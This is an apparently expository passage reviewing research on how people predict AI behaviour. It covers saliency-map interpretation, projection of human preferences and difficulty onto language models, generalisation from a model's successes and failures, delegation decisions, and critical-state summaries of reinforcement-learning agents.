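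$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c)\big)\big], \qquad \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}} .$$

The similarity is the cosine similarity, summed over pixels $i$. It is 1 when both maps show the same pattern and 0 when they highlight entirely different places. The decay rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike.

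The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1987 universal law of generalisation. Under this law, the chance that someone extends a response from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. The copying reader in the grid world also generalised by similarity, but it compared states instead of explanations.

Suppose a picture shows a barn with a weathervane on the roof. The reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the classifier will choose "barn" and a 0.3 chance that it will choose "flagpole". To justify "barn" the reader would mark only the building, and to justify "flagpole" only the weathervane. The classifier's map gives 0.25 to the building, 1 to the weathervane, 0.71 to the sky and 0 to the grass. If each region counts as one pixel, the map has similarity 0.2 to the reader's map for "barn" and 0.8 to the one for "flagpole". With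 $\lambda = 3$ (which cancels where it stands in front of the exponential), the belief in "barn" becomes

$$\frac{0.7\,e^{-2.4}}{0.7\,e^{-2.4} + 0.3\,e^{-0.6}} \approx \frac{0.064}{0.064 + 0.165} \approx 0.28 ,$$

where $e$ is now the usual constant. The reader has switched to "flagpole".

With two labels, only the difference between the similarities matters. The odds on "barn" start at 0.7 to 0.3, and the map multiplies them by $\exp[3 \times (0.2 - 0.8)]$, or about 0.17. A reader who started at 0.95 would be at 0.76 after seeing the same map, and would still predict "barn". If the similarities were swapped, the first reader's belief in "barn" would rise to 0.93, and that reader would be badly wrong if the classifier had chosen "flagpole".

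A map that highlighted only the sky would have similarity 0 to both of the reader's maps, so the formula would leave the belief at 0.7. Many people would presumably take such a strange map as a sign that something had gone wrong, but the formula has no term for that reaction.

### The test on 89 images

Yang, Folke and Shafto preregistered their experiment, which used 89 images and an image classifier called ResNet-50. They deliberately included many errors, so the classifier was right about 30 images and wrong about 59. For each image, participants saw the true label and one wrong label, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. If the classifier had made a mistake, the wrong label was its actual answer. Otherwise, it was a label that the classifier often confused with the true one.

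A control group of 41 people made these predictions from the images alone, and 46 others also saw the saliency maps. In a separate drawing task, 65 people outlined the regions that mattered for the true label and 72 outlined those that mattered for the wrong label. The researchers used the control group's average answers as the prior and the averaged drawings as the reader's own maps, so they only had to fit $\lambda$ to the data.

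The control group expected the AI to be right in 73% of trials, but it was right on only 34% of the images. The saliency maps helped most on images the AI got wrong, where correct predictions rose from about 33% to 47% (the model predicted 45%). On images the AI got right, correct predictions fell from about 86% to 83% (the model predicted 84%). For 33 of the 89 images, people who saw the map predicted the AI less well than people who did not.

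To test which parts of the theory mattered, the researchers compared it with three reduced versions, always predicting an image that they had left out when fitting $\lambda$. The full model had a lower squared error than a version that used only the prior (by 0.014, p = 0.006), so comparing the maps improves the predictions. Replacing cosine similarity with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences raised the error by less (0.005, p = 0.02). The last version replaced the exponential with a symmetric curve that breaks Shepard's law. On the barn picture, it would treat similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 as equally good evidence and leave the belief at 0.7. Its error was 0.015 higher than the full model's (p = 0.003), about as bad as ignoring the map. The results support the rule that greater similarity means stronger evidence more firmly than they support any particular measure of similarity.

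Across images, the model's share of correct predictions correlated with participants' share at 0.86. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior, so it supports the theory less strongly than its size suggests. Predictions in the control group already differed greatly between images the AI got right and images it got wrong, and the maps changed the share of correct predictions by only 8 percentage points on average. The paper gives no correlation for the prior alone, and the researchers had not planned the correlation analysis in advance. The comparison with the prior-only version is better evidence about how people use explanations.

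The theory is about a reader who consults their own explanation, but in the experiment one group drew the maps and another made the predictions. The results therefore show that average drawings help predict average answers, but not that someone with an unusual idea of what makes a barn reads the map in an unusual way. The drawing instructions also differed between the two labels. Participants enclosed the object for the true label, but for the wrong label they enclosed the regions they believed "the robot attended to". They were therefore guessing about the AI, which is not quite the same as explaining their own judgement.

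The formula can handle any number of labels, because the sum in the denominator can run over all of them, but a test with more labels would need a set of human drawings for each one. Text and tables are harder, since cosine similarity between pixels doesn't measure whether two written reasons are alike. Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest using psychological research on similarity in those domains, and say that this would need new experiments. An agent that acts over many steps would also be harder to model, because its reason for one move may depend on what it plans to do later. So far, the evidence for the comparison rule covers saliency maps and two-way choices.

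### When projection helps

A reader who predicts an AI's behaviour only by asking what they would do themselves is right exactly when the AI would do the same. This method takes little effort and is accurate for an AI that mostly makes the judgements people make. It fails when the AI makes errors that people would not make, which is when a supervisor most needs a warning.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, measured this in an earlier experiment with the same classifier and 631 people. They compared participants with an ideal projector, who always knows the true label and expects the AI to choose it. An ideal projector would predict the AI's choice 100% of the time when the AI is right and 0% when it is wrong. Participants who saw no explanation scored 85% and 33%. Those who saw a full explanation,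 with saliency maps and example images of both categories, scored 79% and 44%.

Saliency maps helped people notice the classifier's errors, especially in categories they knew well, where they could see that it was relying on the wrong part of the picture. Well-chosen example images helped people predict the classifier's correct answers, especially in unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of terrier. Randomly chosen examples did not help in this way. To overcome projection, an explanation has to show readers how the AI's grounds differ from their own, and readers can see that difference only if they know what good grounds would look like.

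Both experiments contained about twice as many errors as correct answers, which makes explanations look more helpful than they would be with a more accurate AI. If the 2021 scores carried over to an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would predict it correctly in about 83% of cases without an explanation and about 77% with one. Explanations would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 36% of cases. The loss on correct answers was smaller in the 2022 experiment, so the threshold there would be about 18%. An explanation can still be useful below these error rates, because missing an error often does more harm than doubting a correct answer. But its value then lies in helping people detect errors, which a designer should measure separately.

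It is less certain that participants were projecting at all. Both studies used the true label as a proxy for what participants thought, so someone who expected the AI to see what they saw would give the same answers as someone who expected it to be usually right. Yang, Vong and colleagues point out that people were better at predicting the AI's correct answers in familiar categories, and worse at predicting its errors. But a person who trusted the AI would show the same pattern, because they would know the right answer only in categories they knew. Separating the two beliefs would require questions on which people disagree and no answer is correct.

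### Projecting preferences onto a language model

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices with real money at stake. Some choices were about risk or waiting for a larger payment, some were about giving money away, and two were games against other participants. The same people then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of it. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received but were not told that it was GPT-4o.

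In a September 2025 follow-up, 300 new people faced the same choices and then predicted the average choice of the other participants. The pattern appeared in six of the nine problems.

| Problem | Own choice, January | Predicted for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | Own choice, September | Predicted for other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 31 | 33 |
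| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 85 | 84 |
| Lowest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 296 | 291 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 20 | 24 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

People predicted each other's choices well but GPT-4o's poorly. When they predicted how many of 100 tokens would be given away, their average prediction was off by 4 tokens for other participants and 17 for GPT-4o. For the prisoner's dilemma, the errors were 1 percentage point for other participants and 41 for GPT-4o. In all nine problems, the average prediction for GPT-4o was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 is the human average and 1 is GPT-4o's, these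 predictions ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. He et al. call this anthropomorphic projection.

Participants also showed self-projection: each person's prediction leaned towards their own choice. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. The slope of prediction on own choice was between 0.35 and 0.49 in eight of the problems and 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma. Participants also predicted the AI's gift out of 200 tokens, a decision they had never made themselves. These predictions still followed how generous they had been in the other gift problems, so participants were not just repeating their earlier answers. How much they had been willing to bet explained these predictions far less well.

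People can reasonably use their own choices as evidence when predicting other people, because they belong to the group they are predicting. Here, everyone was predicting the same fixed number, so if generous people expect a generous AI and selfish people expect a selfish one, they cannot all be right, whatever the AI does. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to persist with models after GPT-4o. The tendency to expect humanlike choices depends more on the model, and in a few cases the predictions were closer to the choices of other language models than to those of people. Heavy users of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o more accurately, and their self-projection was not significantly weaker.

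These results support the first half of Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory, since a general belief that AI is accurate cannot explain why people's predictions follow their own taste for risk. They do not test the second half, because nobody in this experiment saw an explanation of the AI's choices.

### How projection leads to over-delegation

He and colleagues work out what these errors would do to someone deciding whether to leave a decision to an AI. Let $b$ be the gap between the AI's choice and the average person's ideal choice, and $\theta$ the gap between this user's ideal and the average. If $b$ is zero on average across problems, handing over the decision costs the user $\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \theta^2$. A user who projects expects it to cost only

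$$r^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] + (1-\rho)^2\,\theta^2 ,$$

where $r$ is the position on the scale from 0 to 1 described above and $\rho$ is the slope of self-projection. The median values in the experiment were about 0.15 and 0.40. A user with these values would count about 2% of the loss from the AI's bias and 36% of the loss from their own unusual tastes, and would delegate far too often.

A better AI can leave such a user worse off. Suppose $r = 0.5$ and a user with average tastes finds studying the problem too much work and would incur a loss of 1 by acting on a default. If the AI's choice is always 2.1 away from the ideal, the user expects a loss of about 1.1 from delegating and keeps to the default. If an update shrinks the gap to 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.9 and delegates, but the true loss is 3.6. Someone who saw the AI's bias correctly would have kept to the default both times. This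 result comes from a model of delegation, and the participants in the experiment never had to choose whether to delegate.

### Whether people project onto AI as they do onto people

Yang, Folke and Shafto assume that people model an AI as they would any other agent. The follow-up by He and colleagues roughly supports this, since people projected themselves onto the AI on average 0.87 times as strongly as onto other people. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found a larger difference between AI and people. They asked 400 people how well they understood how they themselves would judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, and then how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm does it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.76 for the judge and 0.48 for the algorithm. Telling people that the task was easy raised their claimed understanding of their own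 reasoning and the judge's, but not of the algorithm's.

The measures differ, since feeling that one understands a decision is not the same as predicting it. The targets also differ, and a chatbot acting for a user may seem more like a person than a risk score does. Bonezzi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people project more onto those they consider similar to themselves.

Readers also draw on beliefs about machines, as well as on how they themselves would reason. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people expect AI advisers to favour the greater total good more than human advisers do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves, which would not happen if they simply assumed the agents were like them. Readers'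 expectations probably mix their own judgement with a stereotype of machines, in proportions that depend on the system and the question.

If similarity drives projection, making an AI look or sound human should increase it, but there is little evidence that this holds for preferences. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, asked Chinese students whether a decision-maker would divert a trolley to kill one person and save five. Students thought an AI with a cute avatar was less likely to do so than one with a less cute avatar. So appearance can change what people expect an AI to choose, but not necessarily towards what they would choose themselves. In the experiment on human decision-makers' names, 66% of students would have diverted the trolley themselves, yet a childlike name lowered their estimate of how likely the decision-maker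 was to divert it by about 10 percentage points. That looks more like a stereotype of childlike people than projection.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) compared a human-like presentation with a plain "black box" and found that people more often relied too widely on the human-like version, but they studied the projection of task difficulty. The design of He and colleagues could directly test whether a human-like presentation also affects the projection of preferences. One group would predict the choices of a chatbot with a name and a conversational manner, and another would predict the same choices from an unnamed program. A steeper slope in the first group would mean that the human-like presentation had increased self-projection.

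## Generalising from successes and failures to other tasks

People treat a few successes and failures as a summary of a language model's behaviour and extrapolate from them to tasks the model has not yet attempted. A programmer who sees it fix a difficult bug forms a view of how it would write a database query, and a teacher who sees it misspell a word may stop asking it about history. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this extrapolation the human generalisation function and sets out to measure it.

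### How a better model can do worse in use

Let $f$ be a model and $x$ a question. Before seeing any answers, a reader thinks that $f$ will answer $x$ correctly with probability $b(x \mid f)$. After seeing its answer to another question $x'$, the reader revises this to $b(x \mid x', f)$. The human generalisation function gives the revised belief, and the change is

$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f).$$

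If the reader thinks the two questions have nothing to do with each other, the change is zero.

These beliefs matter because they determine what people use a model for. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions. Outside the benchmark, people pick the questions, and they mostly pick ones they expect the model to get right. Let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of a model's work that consists of question $x$, and let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. Its success rate in use is

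$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

A better model gives more correct answers, which raises $t$. But its answers also change what people believe about it, and people may then give it questions it cannot answer.

In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, users can give a model ten questions in each of three subjects: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. A weak model can do only the arithmetic. Its users work this out, give it only those questions, and get 10 right answers out of 10. A stronger model can also do all the multivariable calculus, but none of the single-variable calculus. Its users see it solve multivariable problems and conclude that it can do the easier single-variable ones too. They give it all 30 questions and get 20 right answers. The stronger model's success rate in use is therefore 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model, even though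 it can answer every question the weaker model can and ten more.

The stronger model gives its users ten more right answers and ten wrong ones, so they are worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. Some way of choosing questions for each model will give the weaker one the higher success rate. The proof allows any choice of questions, however strange, so it leaves open whether real people choose that way.

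### How far one answer changes expectations

The researchers ran a survey to find out what people infer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, then revised their estimate. The survey did not name the model, so nobody could rely on its reputation. The questions came from 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of factual exam questions, and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems chosen to be difficult for language models.

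In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people expect of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and they drew most of the next pairs from those it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks.

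They then tested how well several methods could predict the changes on 492 new pairs, with responses from at least eight people for each. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A baseline that used only whether the observed answer was correct scored 0.60, or 0.69 if it also used whether both questions came from the same task. BERT, which had the text of both questions, scored 0.81. What people infer therefore depends predictably on what the questions are about. But the researchers had drawn the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of an earlier ranking by BERT, so 0.81 probably overstates how predictable ordinary pairs are.

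Wrong answers affected more beliefs than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the training data contained many pairs picked for changing beliefs, but the survey responses showed the same pattern. Difficulty seemed to matter too. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect what people expect on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change their minds.

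### The reversal when mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with the answers of eight language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. All eight are now far behind the best models, so the rankings are of historical interest. The comparison scores a reader's belief $b$ about a question by

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The reader gets credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the doubt counts. Each value corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure of it, which is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$.

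With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) and Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, had the worst (0.466). With the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379).

At the higher threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to readers' average doubt about those questions. On the questions each model failed, readers gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The difference is probably because GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, which raised readers' expectations for other questions, including the ones it went on to fail.

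One percentage point is a small difference on which to base a claim about deployment. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. Nobody in the study decided whether to use a model, and a person who was 62% confident would not use one for a job that required 99%. The scores are weak evidence that a reversal happened, though the calculus example shows how one could.

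In one case from the survey, Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. In another, it kept track of the players' positions in a puzzle about a football team but failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

### Judging an AI as one would judge a pupil

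To explain these patterns, Dreyfuss and Raux propose an ability model, in which people think of an agent as having a single level of ability $\theta$ within a domain such as mathematics. The chance of success, $p(\theta, \delta)$, rises with ability and falls with the difficulty $\delta$ of the task. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. If people think that ability in one domain is largely separate from ability in others, the model also explains why one answer rarely changes their beliefs about another question.

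Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. Before seeing any results, a teacher gives the pupil a 0.40 probability of solving a hard problem. The table shows the teacher's beliefs after one result.

| Observed result | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
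|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Fails a hard problem | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Solves an easy problem | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Solves a hard problem | 0.75 | 0.50 |

This is sound reasoning about pupils. It misleads when the reader applies human difficulty to an AI that finds different things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a reader assumes a task has for an AI as

$$\tilde\delta_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A,$$

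where $\delta_H$ is its difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its real difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. It is the same kind of shortcut as assuming that an AI shares one's judgements, except that the reader projects difficulty.

To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and failed about one in five at every level of human difficulty.

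The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on harder problems, putting its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but they would have predicted better by ignoring how hard each problem seemed and assuming 82% for all of them. Researchers have also used a single success rate like this to summarise a robot's behaviour.

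For each extra percentage point of difficulty for humans, participants' expected success rate for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points. Among another 222 participants, who made predictions about a randomly chosen person, it fell by 0.66 points. People may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought ChatGPT was so good at mathematics that difficulty hardly mattered. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the drop was 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which fits the second explanation.

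The researchers also had participants predict ChatGPT's success on a hard problem, see its result on another problem, and predict again. For the problems they used, the fitted effects imply that a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest similarity between tasks as one possible reason why difficulty mattered less for failures. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was both strong evidence of ability and a close match. A failure on an easy problem was strong evidence of low ability but a poor match. If this explanation is right, people infer a general ability and also generalise directly between similar tasks.

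### When an AI is better at only some of the work

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at how such beliefs affect delegation. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems in one set and 23% of the high-school problems in another, while the AI solved 66% of both. Someone who has to assign ten problems of each type can expect these results:

| Arrangement | Grade-school problems solved | High-school problems solved | Total out of 20 |
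|---|---|---|---|
| People do both types | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does only the grade-school problems | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| AI does only the high-school problems | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does both types | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |

The best arrangement is to split the work between people and the AI, but a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI cannot keep to that split. Suppose the manager starts by giving the AI only the high-school problems. The AI solves 66% of them and people solve 23%, so the manager concludes that the AI has more ability than people. The manager therefore expects it to do better on the grade-school problems too, and hands those over.

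Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with complete projection, no split of this kind is stable. Using the AI for everything is stable if it does well enough overall. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a manager who never tries the AI sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

Participants worked through 60 problems, 30 of each type. For each problem, they chose either the AI or a random person to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Afterwards, they decided who would do ten more problems of each type. One group used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used an unnamed "black box", and the instructions avoided comparing it to a person.

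Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it both types of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box (p = 0.016). In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best arrangement, compared with 73% in the black box group (p = 0.046). Most people in both groups therefore chose an arrangement that complete projection rules out, which suggests that projection was partial or affected only some of them.

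The black-box description also lowered people's expectations before they saw any results, which could alone have made them use the AI less. Adjusting for these expectations left the gap in over-adoption at about 20 percentage points. People's final estimates also fit the explanation that they were projecting less, since those who worked with the black box no longer assumed that success on one type of problem went with success on the other.

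The evidence for better decisions is weaker than the evidence for less over-adoption. An earlier sample of 309 people showed the same fall in over-adoption, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so the researchers told the second sample which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. Decisions improved only with that help. Over-adoption was also a fairly minor mistake in this task, losing 1.2 problems out of 20, compared with 4.3 for refusing the AI altogether.

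### Errors that a person would not make

Projection can also make people give up on a system that works. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When it fails, it gives a sound answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a comparison of baby-food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

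Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For some participants, the useless answers were failures that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings. The rest saw equally useless failures that seemed unreasonable. The unreasonable failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used Dewey. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence about later use.

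Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people infer too much from the strange errors. Dewey finds answers using a measure of similarity that differs from a person's, and most of its answers are useful. But they did not test whether an unreasonable error predicts more errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence that human-likeness affects trust than that people should have ignored it.

### An experiment in which difficulty made little difference

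If failures on easy tasks are so damaging, people should pay less for a tool that fails on them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of their 577 participants saw it attempt the same ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them $0.50 for each success. Under the bidding rules, they did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

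More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks had no significant effect. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones (p = 0.161).

The ability model may not predict a difference here, so this result may not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, though it appears to. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so a tool that failed on the simple ones had succeeded on the complex ones. In the example of the pupils, failing an easy problem and solving a hard one has probability 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024 for a strong pupil and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 for a weak one. Solving the easy problem and failing the hard one has probability 0.96 × 0.40 = 0.384 for a strong pupil and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.640 for a weak one. The strong pupil's probability is 0.6 times the weak pupil's in both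 cases, so the teacher should think equally well of a pupil with either pair of results. This is a general property of the Rasch model, a standard model for scoring tests, in which only the number of correct answers matters if everyone attempts the same problems. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a single result, so no success on a hard task could offset a failure on an easy one.

The effect may also have been too small to detect. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about $0.05. In the mathematics experiment, the difficulty of a failed problem changed expectations by about 5 percentage points. With a $0.50 reward, that change would be worth only about $0.025.

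Averaging the bids could also have hidden an effect. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing bids separately for simple and complex diagrams would reveal that this person was generalising well.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a non-human pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. Calculators are very unlike people, but users know what to expect from them. All the errors in the study depended on the diagram's complexity, which participants could see. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with errors that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels.

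Other results from the same study suggest that difficulty had some influence. On a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, failures on easy diagrams lowered scores more than failures on hard ones (p = 0.036, one-sided). Participants who rarely or never followed news and stories about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. This comparison was unplanned but remained significant after correction for multiple tests. People with little other information about AI may rely more on how hard a task is for humans.

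### Carrying an impression from one task to the next

A single answer seldom changes how well people expect an agent to do on an unrelated question, but a longer run of results can. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI assistant for three kinds of work, in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind, saw the correct answer after each one, and repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

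People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Part of this could be temperament, since optimists will give high estimates throughout. There is better evidence that expectations carried over, because the tasks came in random order and the AI's real accuracy on one task predicted people's starting estimate for the next. Real accuracy added nothing to the prediction once the analysis included people's final estimate from the earlier task. A run of good answers about pictures therefore probably raised expectations for grammar, where the AI was usually wrong.

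Biswas and colleagues take a complete reset of the estimate between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A person who does not know how an assistant works can reasonably treat success at one task as weak evidence about another. Carrying over some of the estimate is a mistake when the tasks have little in common, as in this study, where they were designed that way.

Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule would require given how firmly they held their initial views. If ten results justified lowering an estimate by 20 points, the typical participant would lower it by about 10. A misleading first impression therefore lasts longer than it should given the errors people see. It also affects how much people delegate, because participants handed over more items when they thought the AI was more accurate.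 They handed over fewer when they were more confident in their own ability.

All of this took place with clear and immediate feedback. Users who cannot easily check an answer, such as a traveller asking about visa rules, would have fewer chances to correct their initial impression.

### What changes as models improve

GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are out of date, but the findings about readers do not depend on those models' scores. People expected the models to do worse on problems that other people find hard, and a newer model's ability to solve those problems does not make that expectation less likely. The resulting error, however, depends on the model's performance. ChatGPT solved about 82% of problems at every level, so people overestimated it by about 8 percentage points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about 17 on the hardest. If they had the same expectations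 of a model that solved everything, they would underestimate it at every level, by about 10 points on the easiest problems and 35 on the hardest.

The returns to delegation change in a similar way. Giving the AI all the mathematics problems was a mistake only because it solved fewer grade-school problems than people did. If it solved 75% of those instead of 66%, delegating everything would mean solving 0.3 fewer problems out of 20, instead of 1.2 fewer. Above 78%, delegating everything would be the right decision. In an extension of their model, Dreyfuss and Raux show that people who project start using an improving AI too late, and then use it for too much.

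Human difficulty also predicts model performance better for some models and tasks than for others. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores, with 0.47 for GPT-5. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the word game Spelling Bee, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the rate at which models missed answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking of short answers, found no reliable link between how consistently people marked a question and how well language models marked it.

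A reader who knows nothing else about a model benefits from using human difficulty as a guide where the correlation is around 0.5, but not where it is near zero. Dreyfuss and Raux give a related reason for generalising this way. Learning about an AI task by task avoids the errors that come from relying on human difficulty, but it takes many more observations, and someone who waits for them may put off using a system that would have helped.

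*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if its reliability varies from task to task in ways that users cannot infer. Developers could warn users about tasks that look easy but on which the model often fails. They would need to measure what people find easy, because language models are poor judges of it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard students would find exam questions correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

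## What readers infer from the examples chosen and left out

Developers who want to warn people about an agent's weak spots have to decide which cases to show. Amir and Amir point out that a full recording could include an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and a viewer who gives up early may miss the moments that matter. Developers can instead show the states where the most is at stake, which doesn't require a model of how readers fill in the gaps. The resulting summary is short but doesn't resemble the agent's ordinary behaviour, and readers have to allow for that.

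### Scoring states by what is at stake

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn an action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and continues with its policy $\pi$. In their 2018 work on critical states, Huang and colleagues score each state by the gap between its highest action value and the mean of all its action values:

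$$g(s) = Q_{\text{best}}(s) - Q_{\text{mean}}(s) .$$

They call the state critical if this gap exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent has four actions, worth 10, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 2.5, so the gap is 7.5, which is what the agent would lose on average by choosing at random. If the actions are worth 10, 9, 9 and 9, the average is 9.25 and the gap is only 0.75. With a threshold of 5, only the first state is critical.

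HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm by Amir and Amir, subtracts the value of the worst action, instead of the average, from that of the best action. The same two states then score 10 and 1. A state with values 10, 10, 10 and 0, where only one action is a disaster, also scores 10, the same as a state with only one good action. Subtracting the average would give it 2.5. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure suits agents with many possible actions less well, since such an agent would never consider the worst one. For example, a car could swerve into the barrier on almost any road, so almost every state would score high.

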